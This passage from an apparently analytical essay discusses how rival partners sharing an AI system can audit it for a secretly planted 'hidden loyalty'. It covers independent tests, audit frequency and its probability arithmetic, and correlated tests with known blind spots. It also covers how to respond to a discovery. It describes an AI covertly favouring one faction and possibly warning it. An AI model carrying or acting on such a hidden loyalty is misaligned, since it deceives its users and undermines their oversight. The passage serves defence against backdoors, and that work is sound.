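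Each partner should bring his own audit tools. Forethought recommends testing by several independent groups, and rivals are likely to be independent in at least one respect, since none of them wants another's hidden loyalty to survive. The partners can also check the tools by submitting a test model with a loyalty that only one of them knows about. In the inspection game, checking lapsed because honest partners kept finding nothing, and occasional test models would give auditors something to find. Before each release, the partners should compare fingerprints to make sure they are not releasing a test model.

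### How often to check

Repeated audits can deter a faction even if each is weak. Suppose a monthly audit has a 2 per cent chance of finding a loyalty. If the audits are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 1 − 0.98¹², or just over 21 per cent. This is slightly above the level of about 19 per cent at which insertion was no longer worthwhile for the faction in the main example.

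On these figures, the faction's risk passes 19 per cent only after the eleventh audit. A faction that needs its loyalty for a leadership vote in six months faces a risk of about 11 per cent and would go ahead. The partners could audit more often as the vote approaches, or refuse to install any new version of the system in the year before the vote.

The audits are unlikely to be statistically independent if the partners use the same test each time. Suppose the test can detect only one hidden loyalty in ten, and has a 20 per cent chance each month of catching one that it can detect. The average chance of catching a loyalty is then 2 per cent a month, but the chance of catching it within a year is only about 9 per cent, and it can never exceed 10 per cent however long the audits continue. The faction may also know what the test misses, because it probably has a member on the committee that chose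 the test.

The partners would do better to run different tests and keep the details from one another. If three partners each run an independent test with a 1 per cent chance of success per month, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is about 30 per cent. But if each test also has a 1 per cent chance per month of raising a false alarm, an untampered system would trigger alarms just as often, so an alarm would not be evidence of tampering. A weak test is therefore worth repeating only if its false alarms are much rarer than its successes, or if the partners have another way to check each alarm.

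### After a discovery

A partner who finds signs of a loyalty should first save a copy of the system, record its fingerprint and ask someone he trusts to repeat the test. He should do none of this through the shared system, because if it handles his messages and drafts his reports, it may be able to warn the person it is secretly loyal to.

A partner whose test reveals a hidden loyalty has to decide how to tell the others. If he approaches them one at a time, any of them may warn the suspect or ask for something in return for support. If he demonstrates the test to all of them together, each also learns that the others have seen the result, which makes it harder for any of them to ignore.

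The partners should disable the loyalty before they accuse anyone. A faction that expects prison has little to lose by triggering the loyalty at once, and harsher punishments make this more tempting. The partners can take the system off military command, appointments and intelligence, and suspend everyone's permission to edit its instructions, without naming a suspect.

Restoring an older version of the system may remove the loyalty the partners have just found but leave an earlier one they have not. Juniper's restoration of its old constant shows this danger. Retraining the current version may only suppress the loyalty. For the most sensitive work, the partners might be safer using a less capable model from outside the coalition while they examine the records.

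The records also help the partners decide whom to punish, because the system's behaviour shows whom it favours but not who arranged it. Even if the partners are sure who did it, some may not want to expel him. If the strongest member is caught in the earlier example of a coalition whose members have power 3, 4 and 5, the weakest has reason not to help expel him, because he could be expelled next. He would do better to argue for keeping the culprit in the coalition without access to the system, assuming that he and the middle partner can enforce that.

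The partners could also agree in advance to pardon anyone who admits to planting a hidden loyalty before an audit finds it. A partner who planted one as insurance and now regrets it could then confess without being punished. Anyone an audit catches would still face the same punishment, so the pardon should not weaken deterrence much, provided nobody can confess after hearing that the auditors are close.

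A partner who is too weak to accuse anyone can still move his own legal advice, drafting and messages to another system. The faction may notice and guess why, so he would be wise to have an ordinary reason ready, such as cost.
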